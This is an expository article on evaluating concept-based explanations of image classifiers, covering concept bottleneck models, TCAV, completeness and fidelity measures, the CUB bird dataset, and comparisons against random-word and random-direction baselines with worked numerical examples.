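# Evaluating concept-based explanations: accuracy, clarity and entanglement of named concepts

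## Named concepts and the explanations built from them

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, which studies how to make machine-learning models understandable to people. It describes what a model does using named concepts, which are features that people have a word or phrase for, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". Image classifiers work on pixel values, and a map of the important pixels shows where in a picture a model is sensitive but not what it has detected there. Concept-based explanations aim to address this by using the vocabulary of the people who read them, such as wing colour for birdwatchers or bone spurs for radiologists. How well a set of named concepts explains a model is a separate question from how accurate the model is, but published results often mix the two.

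### One photograph through a concept bottleneck model

A model is given a photograph of a male cardinal, a red bird with a thick, cone-shaped beak, and has to name the species. The photograph is the input x, a grid of pixels. A neural network turns the grid into the embedding h, a list of several hundred or more numbers. No single number in h has an agreed meaning, and an ordinary classifier predicts the species directly from h.

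A concept bottleneck model (CBM) puts a readable layer in between. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who gave the design its name, revived an older idea: predict the concepts first, then predict the label from the concepts and nothing else. In the common linear version the two steps are

c = σ(Vh + a)

y = softmax(Wc + b)

Here c is the list of concept scores, one per named concept. Each row of V is a direction in the embedding that belongs to one concept, and the function σ squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1. W is the label predictor, with one weight for each pair of concept and species. Softmax turns the species totals into probabilities, and a and b are constants. With three concepts, two species, no constants and invented numbers, the cardinal might come out like this:

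| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| red wing | 0.9 | 2 | −1 |
| black wing | 0.1 | −1 | 3 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The cardinal's total is 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 2.5 and the tanager's is −0.9 + 0.3 + 0 = −0.6, which softmax converts to about 96% and 4%. The sum also explains the prediction, since "red wing" contributed most of the cardinal's total. A user who sees that the wing is black can intervene by overwriting the two wing scores with 0 and 1. The totals become −0.2 and 3, and the prediction changes to scarlet tanager. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes a number inside the model. It shows what the model would do with another score, not what a different wing would mean for the bird.

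Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two steps. An independent model fits W on the true concept labels, and a sequential model fits it on the scores that the first step produces. A joint model trains both steps at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. In joint training, the species labels influence the concept scores, which makes the scores more useful for predicting species. The scores may also start to carry information about the species label that their names do not express, which researchers call leakage.

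### Concepts from a finished network and concepts from text

A CBM of this kind needs people to label every concept before training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had earlier found a way to obtain concepts from an already trained network. To study "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and striped photographs cluster around (3, 1) and random ones around (1, 1). The CAV is then (1, 0), and a new photograph with activations (2.5, 4)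 has a concept score of 2.5, the inner product of its activations and the CAV.

Kim and colleagues use the vector to test whether a concept matters to a class. For each photograph of a zebra, they calculate whether the network's zebra output rises when the activations move a tiny step along the "striped" CAV. The TCAV score is the share of photographs in which the output rises, so 84 rises in 100 photographs give 0.84. The score ignores the size of each rise, so a tiny one counts as much as a steep one. Because even a small random set of pictures yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues refit the vector against new random photographs, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

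Vision-language models (VLMs) remove the need for example pictures as well. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to predict which images and texts belong together. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space. The score for "red wing" is the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and the phrase's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The phrase's vector thus serves the same purpose as a CAV.

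Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a complete CBM on this principle. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognising each class. Among other filters, they removed every phrase too close to a class name, since a bottleneck containing "cardinal" would explain nothing about cardinals. They then fitted V so that each unit's activity across the training images followed CLIP's scores for one phrase, and dropped the units that followed them poorly. For birds this left 211 concepts. Nobody marks whether a particular bird has a red wing during training, so this last filter checks agreement with CLIP, which may itself be wrong about wings.

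### Building with concepts and explaining with them

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes concepts that take part in the prediction (ante-hoc) from concepts that help to analyse a trained model (post-hoc). In a CBM, the label predictor receives only c, so the sum that gives 2.5 for the cardinal is the predictor's actual computation. It is still unclear whether "red wing" is an accurate name for what the 0.9 measures.

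A CAV explanation makes a weaker claim, because the network it describes never had to use that vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, observes that concept-based approaches typically establish correlations inside a model, not causes. Koh and colleagues add that even where a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. Kim and colleagues defend post-hoc analysis mainly on the grounds that the owner of a working model may not want to replace it. Despite its name, a "post-hoc CBM" is a new model, with a new label predictor trained on CAVs or text vectors taken from a finished network. Its concept weights therefore explain its own predictions, not those of the original network.

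Either way, each concept is a direction in the network's activations, and the concept basis is the set of directions used to express a representation or decision. "Basis" has a looser meaning here than in linear algebra, because the directions may overlap and a hundred of them cannot reach every point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that the directions need not come from names. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time, finds its directions without concept labels. In their account, it has the same underlying geometry as a CBM but selects the directions differently.

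Two comparison models follow from this. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts the label directly from the embedding, without using concepts. Comparing it with a CBM indicates how much accuracy is lost by predicting through concepts. On bird species, Oikarinen and colleagues report 75.96% accuracy for a sparse linear classifier and 74.31% for their CBM on the same features. (Koh and colleagues use "linear probe" to mean a classifier that recovers concepts from activations.) An unnamed baseline keeps the intermediate layer but removes the meaning of its units. The units may be opaque, correspond to random words, or come from an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder. Koh and colleagues use an opaque control, a network with as many bottleneck units as there are concepts, trained only on species labels.

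### The birds

Most of the evidence on CBMs comes from one dataset, usually called CUB. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups from an online identification guide. Most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a body part; belly colour alone has 15 options. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the attributes in each photograph and the positions of 15 body parts.

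Few CBMs train on those labels unchanged. Koh and colleagues found them noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes, each colour is its own yes-or-no label, for example "has_wing_color_red".

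After the vote, all photographs of a species share the same list of 112 labels. A brownish female cardinal has the same labels as the red male, and so does a cardinal whose wings are out of view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can therefore score 100% on the concepts without detecting any of them in the image. This is a property of the processed labels, not of CBMs in general. Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of knee x-rays, has separate concept labels for each image. Caltech, which hosts CUB, also warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, which many image networks train on first, so a network may have already trained on some of the test photographs.

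### Basic statistics

Concept accuracy is the share of image–concept pairs on which the predicted presence matches the annotation. It can be misleadingly high when most concepts are absent, and in Koh and colleagues' CUB labels about nine concepts are absent for every one present, on average. Suppose 10 of the 112 concepts are present in a photograph, and a model marks 8 as present, 6 of them correctly. Precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of the present concepts that it found, is 6/10, or 0.6. Concept accuracy is 106/112, or 95%, but a model that marked nothing would reach 91%. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, argue for precision on these grounds, since a reader of an explanation sees the concepts that the model did use.

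Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 200 equally likely species has about 7.6. Mutual information is how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If exactly 20 of the 200 species have red wings, learning whether the wing is red removes about 0.47 of the 7.6 bits, and the entropy and mutual information would be the same if the concept had a different name.

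### What else an explanation has to do

From early on, researchers wanted concepts to be more than useful for prediction. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) thought "concept" too difficult to define precisely, so they listed three desirable properties instead. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own and that different people attach similar meanings to it. Coherency requires that examples of a concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance, the only property that refers to the model's output, requires that a concept's presence be necessary for the correct prediction of a class.

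ACE cuts the photographs of a class into segments, groups the segments that a network represents similarly, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. In a test of coherency, 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. In a separate test of meaningfulness, participants preferred a concept's segments to random ones in 95.6% of cases. They agreed less about what to call the concepts. When asked to describe their choice in one word, only 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym of it.

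In the test of importance, removing the five top-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. This is a good explanation of a questionable classifier, whose reliance on jerseys would not have been apparent from its accuracy.

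The cardinal shows how little accuracy depends on names. Exchange the words "red wing" and "cone-shaped beak" in the example and every total, and so every prediction, stays as it was, while the explanation becomes false. The measures developed for concept-based explanations therefore address four questions:

- Do the concept scores, taken together, predict the model's output?
- Does the score called "red wing" rise when the wing is red and stay low when it is not?
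- Does that score respond to red wings alone, or also to the cone-shaped beaks that cardinals happen to have?
- Do the names contribute anything that random words, or no names at all, would not?

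## What predictive accuracy shows about an explanation

When a CBM identifies bird species well, it is tempting to conclude that its concepts explain its predictions. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The concept scores predict the label well.
2. Nothing except the concept scores reaches the label predictor.
3. Each concept score means what its name says.

If all three conditions hold, the named concepts explain the prediction. But task accuracy, the share of inputs that get the right final label, is evidence only that the scores predict the label. The model's design determines whether the label predictor receives anything besides the scores, and in a CBM it does not. A correct species label also doesn't show whether "red wing" is the right name for a score.

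A model can identify a bird's species correctly even when the concept that contributed most to its prediction is absent from the bird. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt a post-hoc CBM on CUB, using 112 CAVs from a network that already classified the birds. For each test photograph, they multiplied every concept score by its weight for the predicted species, then checked whether the concept with the largest product appeared in the annotations. It did in 49.3% of all test photographs and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

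When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score without the weights, the figure for correctly classified photographs rose to 85.4%. The highest scores therefore mostly belong to concepts present in the photograph, and much of the mismatch comes from the weights, which the model learns by fitting the species labels.

### Four figures and what they compare

Four different numbers can pass for the accuracy of an explanation. Only one of them depends on the names:

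| Figure | What it compares | Does swapping the names change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The label predicted from the concepts and the true label | No |
| Fidelity | The output rebuilt from the explanation and the output of the model it explains | No |
| Completeness | Accuracy through the concepts and the original model's accuracy, both above chance | No |
| Concept accuracy | The predicted presence of each concept and the annotation | Yes |

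Fidelity measures how often an explanation reproduces the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and a predictor built on its concepts also gets 90 right but makes its ten errors on different photographs. The two disagree on 20 photographs, so the concept predictor's fidelity to the network is 80%. Similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence of fidelity. Oikarinen and colleagues' CBM came within two percentage points of a linear classifier's accuracy on bird species, but with those accuracies the two models could agree on anywhere from about 50% to 98% of the photographs. This problem doesn't arise when a CBM is used to explain only its own predictions.

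Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed completeness as a measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient for a model's predictions:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the original network's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the highest accuracy a predictor of a permitted form can reach using only the concept scores. For example, a network might have 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, where chance is 10%. If the best permitted predictor reaches 74% from the concept scores, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.8.

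To estimate A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues take the inner product of one layer's activations with each concept vector. They train a small network, g, to turn these scores back into activations, which the upper layers of the original network then use to make predictions. Keeping those layers makes the measure depend on the model and avoids training a whole new classifier. The formula still uses true labels in both accuracies, so it does not measure fidelity. For example, the two models above, which are each right on 90 photographs but wrong on different ones, would give a completeness of 1.

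When a single concept and the output are both yes-or-no, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the main term of the score without g. The best strategy is to guess the model's more common output for each value of the concept. Suppose half of the photographs have a red wing, and the model outputs "cardinal" for 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Guessing "cardinal" for red wings and "not cardinal" otherwise matches the model on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%, of the photographs.

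Completeness measures a set of concepts as a whole, so a low value does not show that the concepts already found are irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of several fair coin flips, which is 1 when an odd number of them are heads. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so the completeness of that set is 0. Adding the last flip raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues' method, ConceptSHAP, gives each concept a share of the completeness by averaging how much it raises completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could be added to the set. With two flips, each gets 0.5, although neither alone helps predict the output.

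TCAV scores can also mislead. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that several listed concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the list omits the concept that matters most.

Concepts can have high completeness without having names. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four directions with a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, predictions from these four directions are about 89% accurate. The most frequent words in the passages nearest to one direction included "worst", "awful" and "waste", which suggest an obvious name. For another direction they were "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues could say only that these passages seem to discuss the plot without direct praise or criticism.

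### Concept accuracy when most concepts are absent

When most concepts are absent, concept accuracy runs high and can rank models in the wrong order, so it is a weaker test of whether scores match their named concepts than its dependence on the names suggests. For example, a photograph might have 30 of CUB's original 312 attributes. A model that answers "absent" every time is right about 282 of them, or 90.4%. A second model marks 35 attributes as present, 15 of them correctly. It is more informative because it finds half of the attributes that are present, but its 20 false marks and 15 misses leave it right about only 277, or 88.8%.

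Other measures avoid this by ignoring concepts absent from both the predicted and the annotated list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses the Jaccard index, the number of concepts in both lists divided by the number in either. The second model gets 15/50, or 0.3, and the model that marks nothing gets 0. Panousis and Marcos use precision, which is 15/35, or 0.43, for the second model, and they assign 0 to an image with no active concepts. Precision alone can still overrate a model that marks few concepts, since one that marks a single attribute correctly and misses the other 29 has a precision of 1.

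CUB's species-level labels add to the difficulty, because a model can match them by recognising the species. Saralajew and colleagues found that annotations of single photographs agree with those labels on only about 82% of pairs, so a model that scores well above that must be partly recognising the species.

### Measures of fidelity that run too high

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the usual tests overstate fidelity. They studied methods that find concepts in a trained network without labels and rate each concept's importance for each class. Every new method had its own fidelity test, and nobody had compared the tests.

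One kind of test uses a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the explanation, and compares that output with the model's. Kumar and Ahuja regard the surrogate as a stand-in for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, which is a reason to keep it simple. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP is the network g, which has about a million fitted parameters in their experiment. Readers see the concepts and their importances but none of those parameters. If training g makes up for poor concepts, the improvement counts toward the explanation's score. ICE, which splits activations into non-negative parts, also rebuilds the activations before predicting. Neither surrogate uses the importances, so the importances shown to readers can be wrong without lowering fidelity. Both tests also use only the output for the true or top class, so errors on other classes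 don't affect the result.

Deletion tests remove the most important concepts and treat a large drop in the model's performance as a sign of fidelity. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero may leave part of it behind or disturb other concepts. Painting pixels grey produces pictures unlike those the network learned from, so its behaviour on them is unpredictable. Ghorbani and colleagues' test of importance is open to the same objection, since some of the errors may come from the damage to the pictures.

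Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), has no fitted parameters. For an image with one embedding, the total for class i is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the score of the k-th concept for that class and αᵢₖ is its importance. This is the same arithmetic that gave the cardinal 2.5. SURF then reports two errors. One is the average absolute difference between the model's class totals and the rebuilt ones. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives 96% and 4% and the explanation gives 70% and 30%, this probability error is (0.26 + 0.26) / 2, or 0.26, even though both favour the same class. Kumar and Ahuja use both because probabilities give most weight to the predicted class, while class totals dilute it among all the others.

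No one knows the true fidelity of a real explanation, so to compare the tests they built three explanations whose order is known. They used an image network fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects. The first explanation copies the network's final layer, with one direction per class. The second keeps those directions but draws the importances at random, and the third makes the directions random too. A sound measure should report a larger error at each step. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

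| Surrogate | Copy of the final layer | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, original training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate detects random directions but not random importances. ConceptSHAP's surrogate does best on the fully random explanation, where it picks the network's top class 97.6% of the time, against 9% for the exact copy. However, its error on the class totals rises from 1.97 to 168.2, so whether it improves depends on the error measure. Only SURF ranks the explanations in the expected order. Even with random importances, its surrogate picks the network's top class for 97.5% of images, so a count of matching top classes can fail to reveal that the importances are random.

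SURF's zero error for the copied layer is unsurprising, since its surrogate has the same form as that layer. The rise in its error when the explanation gets worse is more informative. The copied layer also shows that a faithful explanation can be unhelpful. It reproduces the network exactly, but it explains each class by a high score on that class's own direction, which is about as unhelpful as a bottleneck containing "cardinal".

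Kumar and Ahuja then ranked seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active units at a time | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Non-negative parts of the activations | 0.628 | 98.9% |
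| CRAFT | Repeated splitting into non-negative parts | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The first four methods match the network's top class almost equally often, but their probability errors differ by a factor of three. CRAFT matches the top class nine times in ten, yet its probability error is about the same as that of random directions. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. They ran a modified third-party version of ConceptSHAP limited to 100 directions and expected more directions to help, so its poor result calls for some caution.

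The ranking of methods also varies. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on two other image networks as well, but MCD did better at predicting face attributes. HU-MCD's developers had claimed higher fidelity than MCD based on a deletion test, but SURF supports that claim only when both methods use few concepts.

SURF may also be too strict for some purposes. Five of the seven methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to using those concepts on images of other classes. A birdwatcher who asks only why the model chose "cardinal" may not mind a wrong total for "pelican", but anyone who asks why it chose "cardinal" over "scarlet tanager" needs both totals to be right. SURF also applies only to a network's final layer, where the step from activations to class totals is linear.

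### Why accuracy is still necessary

Concepts that predict nothing about a model's output explain nothing about it, however clear their names. Partly for this reason, Panousis and Marcos make task accuracy one of the three components of their metric, so a model that predicts almost nothing correctly scores close to zero.

There is also some evidence that looking for sufficient concepts helps to find the right ones. Yeh and colleagues generated images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels, and asked people to identify the shape behind each discovered concept from its ten closest examples. People identified all five relevant shapes with the team's own method, which optimises completeness, compared with an average of three with ACE and just under four with two standard statistical methods. However, only eight people judged each method, and the team's method also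 rewarded concepts whose closest examples were alike, so its better result cannot be attributed to completeness alone.

An explanation should be faithful to the model, including its mistakes. If a network recognises basketball by the jerseys, an explanation based on the ball might predict the true labels better but would still be wrong about the network. Low completeness is a useful sign that concepts are missing, and Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar suggest that users then label more of them. High accuracy does not show whether the concepts' names are right, so researchers also build bottlenecks from random words and compare the results.

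## Comparing named concepts with random names and opaque models

A CBM's accuracy means little without another model to compare it with, and the choice of that model determines what the comparison measures. Suppose three models classify birds from the same embedding. A linear probe classifies 90% of the photographs correctly, a CBM with 300 named concepts 86%, and a CBM with 300 random words in place of the names 84%. Comparing the named CBM with the probe measures how much accuracy is lost to the bottleneck, here 4 points, while comparing it with the random-word CBM measures how much the names add, here 2 points.

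The second difference is meaningful only if the two CBMs have the same number of concepts, the same training and an equally sparse label predictor. If the named CBM had 300 concepts and the other had 100, the 2 points could come from the extra 200 scores rather than the words.

Random controls can use random words or random directions. Random words go through the same text encoder and training as real concepts. For random directions, the researcher skips both steps and draws every entry of V from a normal distribution. These are easier to produce, but a comparison with them also includes the effect of training. A comparison with Koh and colleagues' opaque bottleneck instead shows how concept labels affect accuracy when the layer's width stays the same.

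Published accuracy losses from the bottleneck are often small. In Oikarinen and colleagues' results, the loss on bird species is 1.65 points. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds its bottleneck from components found by a sparse autoencoder, reports matching or exceeding the accuracy of the original black-box model on all six of its datasets. A small loss is useful to anyone who wants to deploy the model, but a layer that passed on everything in the embedding would also lose no accuracy, whatever names its units had.

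### Why random names can lose nothing

In many recent CBMs the concept scores are a linear function of the embedding, c = Vh, and the label predictor is linear too. Suppose there are as many concepts as numbers in the embedding and V has an inverse. A linear probe with weights w computes wh. Since V⁻¹V changes nothing, the same total can be written as

wh = (wV⁻¹)(Vh) = (wV⁻¹)c

A label predictor with weights wV⁻¹ therefore gives exactly the same output as the probe for every photograph. The derivation doesn't use the meaning of V's rows, so the result holds whether they are named "red wing" and "curved beak" or given two strings of random letters as names.

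A linear probe with weights w = (1, −1) gives a photograph with embedding h = (2, 1) a total of 2 − 1 = 1. The rows of the matrix V = [[1, 2], [3, 1]] are two concepts with arbitrary names. The photograph's concept scores are 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so c = (4, 7). Multiplying w by the inverse of V, [[−0.2, 0.4], [0.6, −0.2]], gives the new weights (−0.8, 0.6). The total through the bottleneck is −0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 1, the same as before. An explanation based on this model would list two concepts with their scores and weights, like any other, but the model is the linear probe written in different coordinates.

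Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* and show that it occurs in practice. They trained linear CBMs on ImageNet100, which contains photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using two lists of concepts unrelated to the photographs. One list consisted of 2,500 random strings of lowercase letters. The other came from Wikipedia's article on Roman law and included words such as "magistrate", "emperors" and "mancipatio". Both models exceeded 85% accuracy. In one example, the Roman law model's top five concepts for a photograph were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

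Random text had already done well in a simpler setting. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with one or more sentences about each class, and DCLIP adds descriptions written by a GPT model to those sentences. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and got about the same accuracy, so an improvement after adding descriptions need not come from their content. Meaning still helped in some cases, as adding a broad category raised accuracy further, especially where class names were ambiguous, such as "cardinal" without the word "bird". These results are not evidence about leakage in CBMs, because the sentences still contained the class names and there was no bottleneck.

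### When there are fewer concepts than dimensions

A bottleneck with fewer concepts than the embedding has dimensions must discard some information. If the example keeps only its first concept, with the row (1, 2), the embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 2) both score 4. The probe gave them totals of 4 and −2, but no weight on this one score can separate them.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much random directions lose on average. Let the embedding have d dimensions and the bottleneck k concepts, with V drawn at random. For any linear classifier with weights w, they compare its output with that of the best linear predictor built on the random scores. The expected squared difference E(k) satisfies

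E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, and λ is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. The proof uses the fact that a predictor given k scores can reproduce only the part of w in the space spanned by the k directions. When those directions are random, each of the d dimensions holds an equal share of w's squared length on average, so the d − k dimensions outside that space hold a share of 1 − k/d. With an embedding of 512 numbers, 128 random concepts leave up to 75% of the maximum error, 384 leave up to 25%, and 512 leave none.

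The theorem is about the size of the output, but a classifier can choose the right class even when its totals are somewhat off, so accuracy can recover before k reaches d. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which random words matched carefully chosen concepts once there were about half as many words as dimensions, provided the label predictor could use all of them.

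A network's activations may also lie in a subspace of m dimensions, where m is much smaller than their formal dimension d. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that m random concepts are then enough to rebuild the activations exactly. This holds even if a function such as σ squeezes each score, as long as the label predictor can undo the squeezing first. Many CBMs don't need this step because the predictor receives the unsqueezed scores.

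Schmalwasser and colleagues compared meaningful concepts with random directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a CLIP network. As they added random directions, accuracy rose towards that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Several kinds of post-hoc concept bottleneck model with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random directions. The names therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy on this dataset, even though the models reached the accuracies that researchers usually report as a success.

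### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy is to limit how many concepts the label predictor may use. The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero entries in W) / (number of classes)

In the earlier example, the cardinal has three non-zero weights and the scarlet tanager has two, so NEC is 2.5. To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the predictor with a penalty on its weights, adjust the penalty until NEC is close to the target, and then set the smallest remaining weights to zero. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5 because a person can easily check five concepts.

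The limit works against random names because of the way they recover the probe. The weights wV⁻¹ usually spread over all the concepts, so a predictor that may use only five of 512 random scores loses most of what it needs. A concept that is a good sign of the class by itself remains useful under the same limit. These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5:

| Dataset and network | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
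|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced the label-free CBM, and Srivastava and colleagues introduced VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and trains on labels from an object detector that searches the photographs for those concepts.

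Random directions do worst in the first five rows, as intended. But in the last row, where the network was already trained on the 200 bird species, they reach 68.91% and beat the label-free CBM by more than 15 points. This network's embedding probably separates species so well that a few directions picked from 512 random ones identify many of them. An NEC of 5 therefore does not guarantee that high accuracy comes from meaningful concepts, and the random baseline must be rerun for each network.

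Fixing the NEC also lowers the accuracy of some designs for reasons unrelated to concept names. The label predictor in the LM4CV method uses every concept for every class, so the method can reach an NEC of 5 only by keeping five concepts in total. Its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is then 3.77%, well below that of random directions.

The limit is also meant to make the displayed explanation complete. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in CBMs trained on CUB without a limit, 49.21% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 98.34% of LM4CV's. A list of the top five concepts from such a model leaves out much of what determined the prediction. For VLG-CBM, trained at an NEC of 5, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

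### Class labels that enter through the annotations

De Santis and colleagues found a way for random names to succeed even under a strict limit. To save computation, VLG-CBM first assigns concepts to classes, then has the detector search each photograph only for the concepts assigned to that photograph's class. If a random string is assigned only to the cardinal, every photograph labeled positive for it shows a cardinal. A score trained on those labels is close to a cardinal detector, and one such score per species is enough to classify the birds.

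On CUB, VLG-CBM with random words came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.67% while using only about 1.5 concepts per prediction, and real concepts did no better. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell for both lists, and the real concepts beat the random words only slightly when few concepts were allowed.

The 6.9-point gap between VLG-CBM and random directions in the last row of the table above is therefore not clear evidence that the names contribute. VLG-CBM's training labels contained information about the species, while the random directions had no training. A random-word control with the same annotation procedure would have revealed the effect of this difference, so it is as important for a control to match in training as in size.

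De Santis and colleagues also replace NEC with a measure based on individual decisions. NEC counts weights, so it severely restricts the vocabulary on a dataset with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts for the whole dataset. Their Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) takes the size of each concept's contribution (score times weight) and counts how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the total. For the cardinal, the contributions have sizes 1.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for a total of 2.7. The two largest add up to 2.6, or 96% of the total, so the count is 2. NCC averages this count over photographs and classes.

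Under this measure, and with every concept annotated on every photograph, VLG-CBM reaches 69.12% on CUB at an NCC of 5. De Santis and colleagues' own model, which takes its concepts from the network itself, clearly beats its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two are similar from about 10 upwards. Even at strict NCC limits, models using random words are still far more accurate than guessing, and De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

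### Adding a non-linear step

Tapli and colleagues instead change how the model computes its scores. In their CBM, the embedding passes through a linear layer, then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a second linear layer that outputs the concept scores. Because of the ReLU, the two linear layers can't be combined into a single matrix, so the derivation with V⁻¹ doesn't apply. They train the CBM's scores to match those of SAIL, a VLM, and then train a linear label predictor on the CBM's scores.

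With this encoder, replacing the concepts generated by GPT-3 with random strings lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points and makes results vary more between training runs. Changing the concepts hardly affects the linear version.

Part of the 25-point gap may come from the number of concepts rather than their meaning. According to the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, the relevant list has 4,751 concepts, against 2,500 random strings. Both numbers exceed the embedding's 2,048 dimensions, so the difference should hardly matter in the linear model, but it might in the non-linear one. The ReLU makes it harder to recover the label from meaningless scores, but the random-string model still reaches around 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 1%.

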